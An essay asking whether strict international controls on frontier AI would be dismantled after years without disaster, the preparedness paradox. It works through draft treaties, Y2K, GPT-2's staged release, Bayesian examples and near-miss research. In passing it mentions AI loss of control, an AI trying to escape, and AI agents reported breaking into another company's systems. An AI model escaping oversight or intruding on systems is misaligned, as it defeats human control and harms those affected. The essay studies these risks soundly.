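# The risk of dismantling AI controls once the danger seems to have passed

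## The argument and the controls it concerns

Safety measures can lose public support because they work. If governments restricted the most dangerous kinds of AI development and no disaster followed, people might come to think the warnings were exaggerated, and the restrictions might end while the danger remained. Disaster planners call a similar pattern the preparedness paradox, in which successful protection makes the danger it averted look smaller than it was. For AI, this problem is still in the future, because no government or international body yet has the authority to impose such restrictions.

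### Frontier AI and the case for a handoff

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek do most of that work. Some of them openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ranked the dangers of superintelligence in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. He put loss of human control first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, job loss, and terrorists with biological weapons.

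People who share these fears often favour a handoff, a transfer of authority over frontier AI from companies to a state, or from states to an international body. (Some writers use the same word for giving control to AI systems themselves. That is a different matter, and the word never has that meaning in what follows.)

The main reason for a handoff is the race between developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a collective action problem in which a company may fear the technology and still build it because it expects a rival to do so anyway. One country cannot fix this alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint US-Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would likely gain a couple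 of years.

Security is another reason. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might build the technology under state protection, describes the companies as "unable, for cultural and economic reasons, to embrace the security culture" that superintelligence requires. A further reason is who would end up in charge. Scher and colleagues estimate that perhaps one to ten people would control an obedient superintelligence built by a private company. Public authority also has support inside the industry. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 1,000 company employees had signed a petition for governments to have the ability to slow development.

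A handoff has its own risk, because a state that tracks chips and monitors researchers can abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

### What a control arrangement would contain

A control arrangement is the set of laws, treaties, agencies, inspections and limits that restrain the development or use of frontier AI. Two detailed proposals show what a strict one might look like. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good choices and other governments behave as they plausibly would. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

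Both begin with computing power, or compute, because developers train frontier models on thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft treaty counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs are unrestricted. These limits are severe. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times the permitted maximum. Plan A instead caps how capable new models may be, and the two countries raise the cap together.

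A limit on training would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were. The treaty would forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to quite small firms and laboratories. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and informants. Plan A includes a similar search. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports the plan's estimates that the search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a secret project running on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

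Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing, especially whether they are running existing models or training new ones. The treaty would give inspectors continuing physical access until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Under Plan A, the United States and China would have auditors working in each other's data centres. Each country would still regulate its own companies, as Kokotajlo explained in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Plan A would therefore give an international body much less authority than the word "treaty" might suggest.

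The proposals differ on research. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit work that leads toward superintelligence, because a fixed limit on compute weakens every year unless research slows too. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would need only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without asking permission. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it would make companies publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous work and governments can agree to ban it. When a reader in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan asked for bans on publication, one reply was that they would probably damage the public's ability to assess AI risks. This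 affects whether controls survive, because voters have little evidence for judging the danger when research is secret.

The proposals also differ over how long the controls should last. The draft treaty has no target year for lifting restrictions, which would stay until the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues suggest some relaxation conditions, tests agreed in advance that must be met before a limit is loosened. These include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably act in human interests), an expert consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

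In the Plan A story, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027 and AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. The United States and China make their deal in 2029, one year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They halt new training while they negotiate the details, then let capabilities rise under supervision until about 2035, when they pause at the level of the best human experts. During the pause, vast numbers of these expert-level AIs work on alignment. Work toward superintelligence resumes in 2040, although the plan allows a longer pause if alignment remains unsolved. Semafor compared the story to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Rodriguez and Cox report that its writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent.

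The rules in force in December 2026 are far lighter. In the European Union, makers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028. American federal safeguards remain voluntary, as Jonathan Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, and several bills in Congress have yet to become law. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Finland and Norway have proposed an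 international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed on to and the EU backs, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The EU was still seeking a global pact in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. No binding international regime limits training runs, tracks chips or sends inspectors into data centres.

### Acute danger, latent danger and dismantling

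Strict controls would probably begin in a time of acute danger, when many people see disaster as possible and near. The autumn of 2026 has some signs of such a time. Agents built by OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Uuk cites voter surveys suggesting that worries about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress. In Plan A, a series of similarly alarming events persuades the American government to act.

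Latent danger is danger that controls suppress and that would return if governments lifted them. If the draft treaty took effect and everyone obeyed it, the acute danger would be over, but most of its causes would remain. The chips would still exist, the factories could make more, and thousands of people would still know how to train a model. Halting development would not by itself teach anyone how to align a superintelligence. How fast the danger could return depends heavily on what happens to chips and algorithms in the meantime.

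Dismantling means ending a control arrangement, by any of five routes:

- Repeal: a parliament votes to remove the limit on training runs from its law.
- Expiry: New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran out in 2026.
- Withdrawal: North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.
- Loss of funds: a budget cut leaves an AI inspectorate with its full legal powers and no inspectors.
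- Lack of enforcement: a regulator learns of a forbidden training run and does nothing.

A repeal makes headlines. An inspectorate can wither for years before anyone outside it notices, because the law stays on the books.

### The argument in five premises

1. Working controls prevent the harm that would show they were needed.
2. People judge danger by the harm they see.
3. Political support for controls follows perceived danger.
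4. Without that support, governments dismantle the controls.
5. The danger is still there, and it returns.

If the draft treaty reached its fifteenth year without a catastrophe, a thirty-year-old voter would barely remember the events that led to it, but she would see its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues themselves list the main ones: useful AI that nobody may build, a burden on industry and financial markets, the loss of America's lead, and the chance that inspections leak secrets. A candidate who offered to end the treaty could point to fifteen safe years, while its defenders would have to describe a disaster that did not happen. In this scenario, the treaty is abandoned and developers resume work with whatever chips and methods have accumulated since it began.

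Each of the five premises is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33 per cent. That is too low to predict the outcome, but it is still a large risk when the danger might include human extinction.

The argument can also fail at different steps. Controls do not hide every sign of danger, since inspectors may catch a smuggler or engineers may catch an AI trying to escape. People may trust experts about harms they have never seen. Agencies and treaties sometimes outlive the enthusiasm that created them. The danger may also really have gone, and both proposals are meant to provide time to achieve that. If researchers solve alignment in year twelve and support for the controls collapses in year fifteen, the argument loses most of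 its force, at least for the risk of losing control of AI.

The risk therefore depends largely on whether the alignment problem is solved before the public loses patience with the controls. Plan A needs its deal to hold for about eleven years. The draft treaty might have to last several times as long, which gives people far more time to forget why they wanted it. Even eleven years may be optimistic. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade would probably not be enough if humans did the alignment research alone, and his schedule depends on trustworthy AIs doing most of it.

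### Who has applied this reasoning to AI

Nobody appears to have published the full argument about AI controls. Commentary linking the preparedness paradox to AI is brief and mostly about why the public distrusts warnings, not what would happen to strict controls after years of success.

Several writers do expect an AI agreement to end too early, but for other reasons. The forum post *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the plan's argument that "treaties can't last forever" and that even a well-run total halt could plausibly collapse "within a decade or so" into another race. This expectation is a large part of why the plan favors supervised progress over a complete stop. Alexander cites two nuclear precedents, New START, which ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 before it expired, and the 2015 deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. Tension between governments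 damaged New START without anyone having to decide that nuclear weapons were harmless.

Scher and colleagues likewise admit that their treaty may not last as long as the danger does. The threats they name are countries that stay outside it and members that cheat. Leaders who suspected a secret project might cancel the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. They would be ending the treaty out of fear, while taking the technology more seriously than ever.

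Plan A's safeguard against collapse is to build each side's new data centres within the rival's reach, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal breaks down, the owner is supposed to destroy the machines before the other side can seize them. This might well deter a government from cheating. But if Washington and Beijing both concluded, after a decade without a disaster, that the deal had been a mistake, the safeguard would not help, because they could agree to end it and keep every chip.

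## The prevention paradox, the preparedness paradox and similar ideas

If the United States and China ended a successful AI deal because nothing had gone wrong, their error would be an example of the preparedness paradox. Many commentators would call it the prevention paradox, but that term properly refers to an older finding about heart disease and who benefits from preventing it. Several other ideas resemble the preparedness paradox, and it matters which one applies, because in some cases the danger would return without controls and in others it never existed.

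### Rose's prevention paradox

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist who worked on preventing heart disease, observed in *Strategy of prevention* (1981) that a measure which "brings much benefit to the population offers little to each participating individual".

This happens because so many people are at ordinary risk. In a 1985 paper Rose gave figures for Down's syndrome, which is more common in babies of older mothers. Mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78 per cent of all babies and 51 per cent of those with Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over had a risk of at least 13 per 1,000, but they had only 1 per cent of all babies and 13 per cent of those with Down's syndrome. Screening only mothers aged 40 and over would miss about seven in eight cases.

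Lowering everyone's risk slightly can therefore save more lives than treating the few people in great danger. Rose calculated that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by a modest 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30 per cent of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. But the benefit to each person can be tiny. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, imagines 300 million people who each have a 2-in-10-million chance of dying from some disease. A measure that halves the risk prevents 30 expected deaths, while each person gains about as much safety as an average American gives up on one car trip.

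Nobody in Kelleher's example has misjudged the danger. Someone who knew all the figures could still decide that the measure wasn't worth the trouble for her. Rose's paradox is about how thinly a benefit is spread, so it would hold even if everyone judged the risk accurately.

The arithmetic transfers badly to the worst AI risks, because heart attacks strike people one at a time, while human extinction would kill everyone together. If a treaty cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points, every person's chance of dying that way would fall by five points, an enormous benefit by the standards of public health. Rose's account of motivation does transfer. He thought people mostly act for large, immediate rewards, and prevention offers few of those. Under a strict AI treaty, a patient might wait years longer for a drug that a more capable system would have found. She would feel the delay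 but would never notice that she had avoided extinction.

Rose also warned that a small risk can cancel a small benefit. In one trial, a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year. Belief in a small risk can also cancel a benefit. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a history of opposition to vaccines, a 1974 study described 36 children who had severe neurological complications after a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. British immunisation rates fell quickly, even though an official committee judged the risk extremely low. The first of three major whooping cough epidemics soon followed.

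Successful prevention can shrink the individual benefit further. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, which credits vaccines with saving 154 million lives since 1974, notes that vaccination also reduces the spread of disease in the community. One more vaccinated child then gains less direct protection because she is less likely to encounter the infection. Her parents would be right to think she gains less, but the preparedness paradox begins if they wrongly conclude that the disease was never dangerous.

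### How the preparedness paradox got its name

The preparedness paradox is a mistake about the danger itself, in which successful precautions lead people to think it was never serious. Governments did a great deal to reduce acid rain, for example, but in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that it could never have been worth worrying about, since nobody talked about it any more.

The term "preparedness paradox" originally referred to military spending. General Omar Bradley used it in July 1949 at a congressional hearing about a proposed crossing of San Francisco Bay. He meant that spending too much on an army could bankrupt a country, but spending too little would leave the army unfit to fight. Later writers used the phrase in other ways. In a 2017 survey, the consulting firm Roland Berger applied it to aerospace executives who felt ready for political upheavals they could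 not influence but unready for new technology, which they could.

The present meaning spread with COVID-19, often under Rose's label. In April 2020 the German virologist Christian Drosten complained of a "prevention paradox" because Germans saw that their hospitals were coping and could not understand why the shops had to close. He thought they should look at New York or Spain. (A worldwide halt to AI development would leave no New York to look at.)

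This looser use of Rose's phrase predates the pandemic. Simon Chapman, an Australian public health researcher, wrote in *The paradox of prevention* that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens", and joked about a television series in which viewers tune in to learn whether Betty's blood pressure is still down. In *The rule of rescue*, published in The Conversation, he dated the remark to 1996 and said he could not name one person who would certainly benefit from a preventive policy.

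Calling something a preparedness paradox assumes that the danger was real and that the protection worked, and each claim needs separate evidence. A lack of harm is not enough, because an official who had spent millions protecting London from tigers could also point to years without an attack. The next section uses probability to examine how far a quiet period should change an estimate of the danger.

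### Similar ideas

A self-defeating prophecy is a warning that causes people to prevent what it foretells. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, but the forecast turns out wrong because the people heed it and repent, and God spares the city. A preparedness paradox may follow if the citizens later decide that Jonah's warning was baseless, but they could just as well thank him. Protection can also work without a prophecy, as a fuse does in a house whose owner has never thought about electrical fires.

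Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risks when they feel protected. Once a levee keeps a river out, families may build houses on the flood plain even if they know how dangerous the river used to be. A flood that breaks the levee then does more damage than it would have done before they built there.

The strength of this effect is disputed, even for seat belts, which Rose had used as an example of prevention. The British geographer John Adams argued that belts could increase accidents by giving drivers a false sense of security. *Seat belts* (Adams, 2009) reproduces a 1981 letter in which the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents told members of Parliament that his thesis was unproven. According to The Independent, Adams's figures showed about 5 per cent more road deaths in countries that had introduced belt laws in the 1970s, and there was evidence that deaths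 among British cyclists and pedestrians rose by about 10 per cent after the 1983 law. The Society later claimed that the law had saved 60,000 lives. National death rates also depend on traffic, roads and drinking, so these comparisons cannot settle the dispute. A false sense of security could likewise lead an AI company to cut its own safety staff if it trusted government inspectors to catch every mistake.

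People can become complacent about a danger even when nobody has done anything to reduce it. Those living below a volcano, for example, may stop thinking about it after a century without an eruption. This possibility complicates the argument about AI controls. If public attention to AI risk would fade within ten years anyway, the success of the controls would not be the cause, and publicizing that success may do little to restore attention.

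A false alarm is a warning about a danger that was never there. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists had examined such fears and found no danger. The collider started without harming the Earth, and the public was right to stop worrying.

These ideas differ most sharply in what would happen if the protection ended:

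| Idea | Was there a danger? | What would follow if protection ended? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness paradox | Yes | The danger returns |
| Self-defeating prophecy | Yes | The danger returns, unless people have removed its cause |
| Risk compensation | Yes | The danger returns, perhaps larger than before |
| Complacency | Yes | Little changes, because there may have been no protection |
| False alarm | No | Nothing happens, and people save the cost |

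People who repeatedly raise false alarms may lose the public's trust, like the boy who cried wolf, whom nobody believed when a real wolf came. Critics often accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, has remarked that people discount the warnings because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended.

Part of the charge rests on confusing precaution with prediction. The draft treaty's limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which people have used since early 2025 without catastrophe. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to allow for better algorithms and do not claim that R1 itself could destroy anyone, so R1's record does not show that they raised a false alarm. Still, a low limit is harder to defend politically, because opponents can point to harmless systems that would have been illegal.

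Exaggeration is harder to defend. Allmark and Tod (2006), in *How should public health professionals engage with lay epidemiology?*, discuss how Rose's paradox can tempt health officials to overstate a risk when an honest account of a small personal benefit will not change anyone's behaviour. Earlier researchers had called this "worthy dishonesty". The public notices, because people know a heavy smoker who lived to ninety and remember when the advice on alcohol was different. Allmark and Tod reject the practice even where it would work. An AI campaigner who promised disaster by 2030 to win strict controls would face an additional problem. If no disaster had occurred by 2031, people might be unable to tell whether the controls had worked or the campaigner had invented the threat.

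### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the standard example of both an averted disaster and a foolish panic. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 could then get minus 65. Journalists and officials worried about banks, power grids, aircraft and nuclear weapons.

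The fault was real and caused trouble well before the deadline. By 1997 a grocer in Michigan was suing the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Programmers searched old software for dates, rewrote or replaced it, and tested systems by setting their clocks forward. The American Commerce Department estimated the national cost at about $100 billion, and common estimates of the global cost range from $300 billion to $600 billion. A centre backed by the United Nations shared advice between countries, and American and Russian officers worked together so that a computer error would not be mistaken for a missile attack.

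Very little broke on 1 January 2000. The American military briefly could not process data from some spy satellites, and radiation-monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant without endangering anyone. A more serious fault, unnoticed until May, caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

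Those who call the response to Y2K an overreaction can make a good case by pointing to places that prepared less. Italy, Russia and South Korea reportedly did far less than the United States or Britain and suffered no obvious disaster. Fewer than a third of American schools had finished repairing their critical systems by September 1999, yet schools opened in January much as usual. The Australian economist John Quiggin has argued that many organisations could simply have waited to see what failed and then fixed it. Because 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, they would have had the weekend to start.

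The comparison is weaker than it looks, however. Countries that started late could buy software that American and British firms had already corrected, and some of them depended less on computers. Failures also matter less in a school, which can use paper registers for a week, than in a large bank, which could miscalculate interest on millions of accounts. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas, who worked on the repairs, has insisted that programmers found and fixed many serious errors. Few people besides the programmers saw those errors, which helps explain why the public was less impressed.

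No single label covers every part of Y2K. For banks and other large users of old software, it was a self-defeating prophecy, because the warnings prompted repairs that then made the warnings look silly. Concluding from this that the banks had never been at risk is an example of the preparedness paradox. The fear that planes would fall from the sky was much closer to a false alarm, and some of the money spent on Y2K was probably wasted. A better estimate of how much would require comparing similar organisations that did and did not repair their software, but few people kept the necessary records.

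Y2K is also an easy case in that corrected programs stayed correct, so governments could close their Y2K offices in 2000 without bringing the danger back. Restrictions on AI training would not by themselves repair anything, so the danger could return if they were lifted.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. The company published only a small version at first. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and studied their effects. It published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

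Critics have since cited the episode as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. They often misremember the warning, which was about deception and abuse, not human extinction. OpenAI had also presented the delay as an experiment in responsible publication, so it had not predicted that an immediate release would lead to disaster.

The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model gave only weak protection against serious harm. In August 2019 two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could use their copy for more than two months before OpenAI released the original in November. No restriction remained after that, and no large wave of misuse followed. The delay did give researchers nine months to study the model, and OpenAI built a detector that identified about 95 per cent of the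 full model's output in tests. GPT-2 would be a case of the preparedness paradox if websites had used such tools to stop a wave of fake text.

"False alarm" therefore best describes the warning about GPT-2 itself, at least if that warning was about serious harm. The general worry is better supported, because propagandists later used more capable language models to write their material, as OpenAI reported in 2024. The company may have been right about the kind of misuse but wrong about which model would make it worthwhile.

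This verdict could change if investigators traced many frauds or propaganda campaigns from 2019 and 2020 to GPT-2, which would show that people had missed the harm. It could also change if records from social media companies showed that their staff used the nine months to build defences that then blocked a great deal of generated text. Without such evidence, the lack of visible harm after November 2019 strongly supports the verdict, because the protection had ended by then. OpenAI could risk this test because a mistake would probably have led to more spam and fake news. A government that tried the same test by lifting its limits on superintelligence might be unable to restore them.

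## What a quiet period shows about the danger

Suppose a strict AI treaty has been in force for ten years and no disaster has happened. A government that keeps its controls has to judge the danger while those controls are still suppressing it. Ten quiet years under good controls are therefore very weak evidence that the danger was never real.

### Three people and one quiet decade

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. When the treaty begins, there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real. If it is real, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent a year without controls and 1 per cent a year with them. If it isn't real, the chance of disaster is zero with or without controls.

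Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief in light of new evidence. The new odds that the belief is true equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the belief is true and divided by its probability if the belief is false. Evidence that is almost equally likely either way should therefore barely change the belief.

To illustrate the rule, suppose 2,000 worlds sign the treaty and the danger is real in 1,000 of them. Each dangerous world has a 99 per cent chance of staying quiet in any one year, so about 904 of them are still quiet after ten years (0.99<sup>10</sup> is about 0.904). All 1,000 safe worlds are quiet too. A person who knows only that her world has been quiet could be in any of these 1,904 worlds, and the danger is real in 904 of them, or 47 per cent.

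An inspector who knows how well the controls work would arrive at that figure. A voter who has forgotten that the controls exist would expect only about 107 of the dangerous worlds to stay quiet for ten years (0.8<sup>10</sup> is about 0.107), so she would put the chance that the danger is real at 107 in 1,107, or 10 per cent. An auditor who remembers the controls but gives even odds that they do nothing would expect about 506 of the dangerous worlds to stay quiet: 452 of the 500 where the controls work and 54 of the 500 where they don't. She would put the chance at 506 in 1,506, or 34 per cent.

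| Person | View of the controls | Dangerous worlds still quiet | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | They work | 904 of 1,000 | 47% |
| Voter | Forgets that they exist | 107 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Auditor | Even odds that they do nothing | 506 of 1,000 | 34% |

Only the voter makes a mistake. Her arithmetic is correct, but it describes a decade without controls, and she has just lived through a decade with them. If the treaty ended, she would put the chance of disaster in the following year at about 2 per cent, when the inspector would put it at about 9.5 per cent. (Whether either figure justifies keeping the treaty depends on what the treaty costs.)

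The auditor is merely uncertain, and if nobody has ever tested the controls, her doubt may be quite reasonable, like a Londoner's doubt about what the tiger budget achieved. A reminder would be enough to correct the voter, but the auditor needs evidence about the controls.

The auditor should still learn from the quiet decade that the controls are unlikely to be useless against a real danger, because a real, unrestrained danger would probably have become apparent by now. Her 34 per cent consists of a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real and the controls work, plus a chance of less than 4 per cent, which she can nearly rule out, that the danger is real and the controls are useless. She would learn much less from a second quiet decade, which would lower her estimate only from 34 to 29 per cent.

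The inspector learns very slowly from quiet. She would need about 220 quiet years to lower her estimate to 10 per cent, which the voter reached in ten. She would learn faster if the controls were worse. If they let disaster through with a probability of 5 per cent a year, ten quiet years would lower her estimate to 37 per cent. If they were perfect, it would stay at 50 per cent however long the quiet lasted. In this sense, the first premise is correct that working controls prevent the harm that would show they were needed.

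A quiet decade also does little to settle old arguments about the danger, and neither side can fairly claim that events have proved it right. A politician who was 90 per cent sure of the danger when the treaty began should still be 89 per cent sure, and an opponent who started at 5 per cent should now be at about 4.5 per cent.

The example treats the danger as fixed, which is an important simplification. A real danger might shrink as alignment research advances or grow as better algorithms spread, and the ten years could look equally quiet either way.

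### How people respond when disaster doesn't come

The second premise is that people judge danger by the harm they see. If it is true, many people will reason like the voter. *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* (Meyer, 2012) came close to testing the premise with a computer game about hurricanes.

He recruited 203 students and staff at an American university, paid them $10 each, and offered a few of them up to $50 more for good play. Each player owned a house worth 50,000 imaginary dollars. As a storm approached, players could buy up to half protection for 500 dollars or complete protection for 2,500, and the protection lasted only until the storm had gone. Afterwards a screen showed the damage to the house and the damage it would have suffered without protection.

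Players who bought protection tended to buy more of it if the previous storm had cost them money. If they had escaped a loss, they bought less, and Meyer found no sign that it mattered whether their protection had worked or the storm had missed them. They made the same mistake as the voter, moments after a screen had shown them the correct comparison.

The finding applies to how much protection players bought. Whether they bought any depended mainly on how close the storm came, so they did not simply forget that hurricanes were dangerous. They also improved with practice, buying complete protection when a storm warranted it 33 per cent of the time in the first year and 50 per cent in the third.

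In a second experiment, with 130 new players, some improvements to the house were permanent and others lapsed at the end of each storm season. Average protection eventually rose above 80 per cent. But at the start of a new season, players tended to wait until storms reminded them before replacing the lapsed half.

Meyer explains this behaviour with a simple model of learning by trial and error:

P<sub>t</sub> = αP<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − α)x<sub>t−1</sub>

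P<sub>t</sub> is the chance that a person buys protection this year. It is a weighted average of last year's chance and last year's experience, x, and α sets how slowly she changes her habits. If a storm came, x is 1. If none came, x is the weight she gives to imagining what a storm could have done, which might be 0.2. With x at 0.2 and α at 0.6, someone who was certain to buy protection would have only a 26 per cent chance of buying it after five quiet years. Her chance would never fall below 20 per cent, because imagined storms still have some effect on her. If they affected her as much as real ones, her chance would not fall at all. A successful AI treaty would put the public in a similar position, because people could only imagine the disasters it prevented.

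The game is a poor model of politics because its players decided alone, while voters can read newspapers, listen to experts and argue with their neighbours. Meyer points out that contact with others could make people wiser, or it could make neglect the norm.

### Near misses

A real control arrangement would probably have some narrow escapes. For example, an inspector might discover an illegal training run only because a disgruntled engineer happened to call. Researchers call an event a near miss if it could well have ended in disaster and luck prevented it.

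People often treat near misses as successes. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports a study in which students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager who failed.

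Dillon and Tinsley then had students operate a simulated Mars rover, giving them estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer and paying them according to how they did. Students who read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses took more risks than those who didn't. They generally had not lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but they felt less threatened by it. Publishing better risk estimates may therefore not be enough to protect an AI treaty, because a voter could accept the inspector's 47 per cent and still stop worrying.

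Depending on how people interpret a near miss, it can also alarm them. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about a household in the path of a hurricane, a cruise during the hurricane season, and an oil rig threatened by a storm, comparing people with different levels of experience of such hazards. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and led people to take more precautions.

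The same near miss can make people feel safer or more at risk. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes or that it narrowly escaped disaster. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first interpretation a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one, and reports that people are more likely to reach the second when they see some harm. An announcement that inspectors had stopped an illegal training run might therefore reassure people. If it also explained that the inspectors had found the run by accident, two days before it finished, people would have more reason to worry.

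People usually seem to feel reassured, at least in experiments. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for safety professionals, describes the research as unequivocal on this point. Evidence from real storms is more mixed. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year, the earlier unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions, according to a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that Dillon describes. So the second premise identifies a real tendency, but people can resist it when they can clearly see a new threat coming, which might not be possible with latent danger from AI.

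### Disasters that leave no survivors

It is also hard to learn from the past because some of the feared AI disasters would kill everyone. Nobody can look back on human extinction the way people look back on a flood or a war. Every generation that examines its history will therefore find that humanity has survived so far, no matter how much luck that took.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses giant volcanic eruptions to illustrate the problem. Suppose an enormous eruption has a 50 per cent chance of occurring during a million years of human evolution, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 such planets, 500 have the eruption, and humans survive on only 50 of those. They also survive on the 500 planets that have no eruption. If the survivors on all 550 inhabited planets studied their geology, 9 per cent would find that an eruption had occurred.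 The true frequency, 50 per cent, is more than five times as high.

The gap widens as the disaster becomes deadlier. If the eruption always killed everyone, no one alive would find one in their past, even if such eruptions were common. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history alone gives no reliable estimate of the probability of an event certain to cause extinction. They limit the claim to hazards that people estimate mainly from the Earth's record, such as craters and volcanic ash. Astronomers who look for asteroids with telescopes have evidence that does not depend on who survived.

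This reasoning suggests that the treaty inspector should learn nothing from the quiet period. If the disaster means extinction, anyone alive in the tenth year will remember ten quiet years whether or not the danger is real, so her estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

The main objection is that survival is evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. Although he could never have observed his own death, he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, suppose that 1,000 safe worlds and 1,000 dangerous ones went ten years without controls. People would remain in all of the safe worlds but in only about 107 of the dangerous ones, so a person who finds herself alive has good reason to think that her world is safe.

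This objection seems right about whether the danger exists. A narrower warning still holds, which is that nobody should infer from the absence of past extinctions that the true rate is zero. The dispute matters a great deal for a world that has had no controls, where the estimate is 50 per cent on one view and 10 on the other. It hardly matters under the treaty, where the inspector's estimate is 50 per cent on one view and 47 on the other.

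Survival can also make a careless policy look wise. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) compares two civilisations, one that deflects incoming asteroids and one that ignores them. People in the careless civilisation can call their policy a success until an asteroid hits, and then nobody is left to admit the error. The careful civilisation is safer, and because it keeps detecting and deflecting asteroids, its people also have a record of the danger even though none has ever struck.

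### Telling a safe world from a restrained one

The staff of an AI control arrangement could produce a similar record by looking for evidence that would show whether there is no danger or the controls are holding it down. A quiet year barely helps to distinguish the two, because the inspector expects one with certainty if there is no danger and with a probability of 99 per cent if the controls are holding it down.

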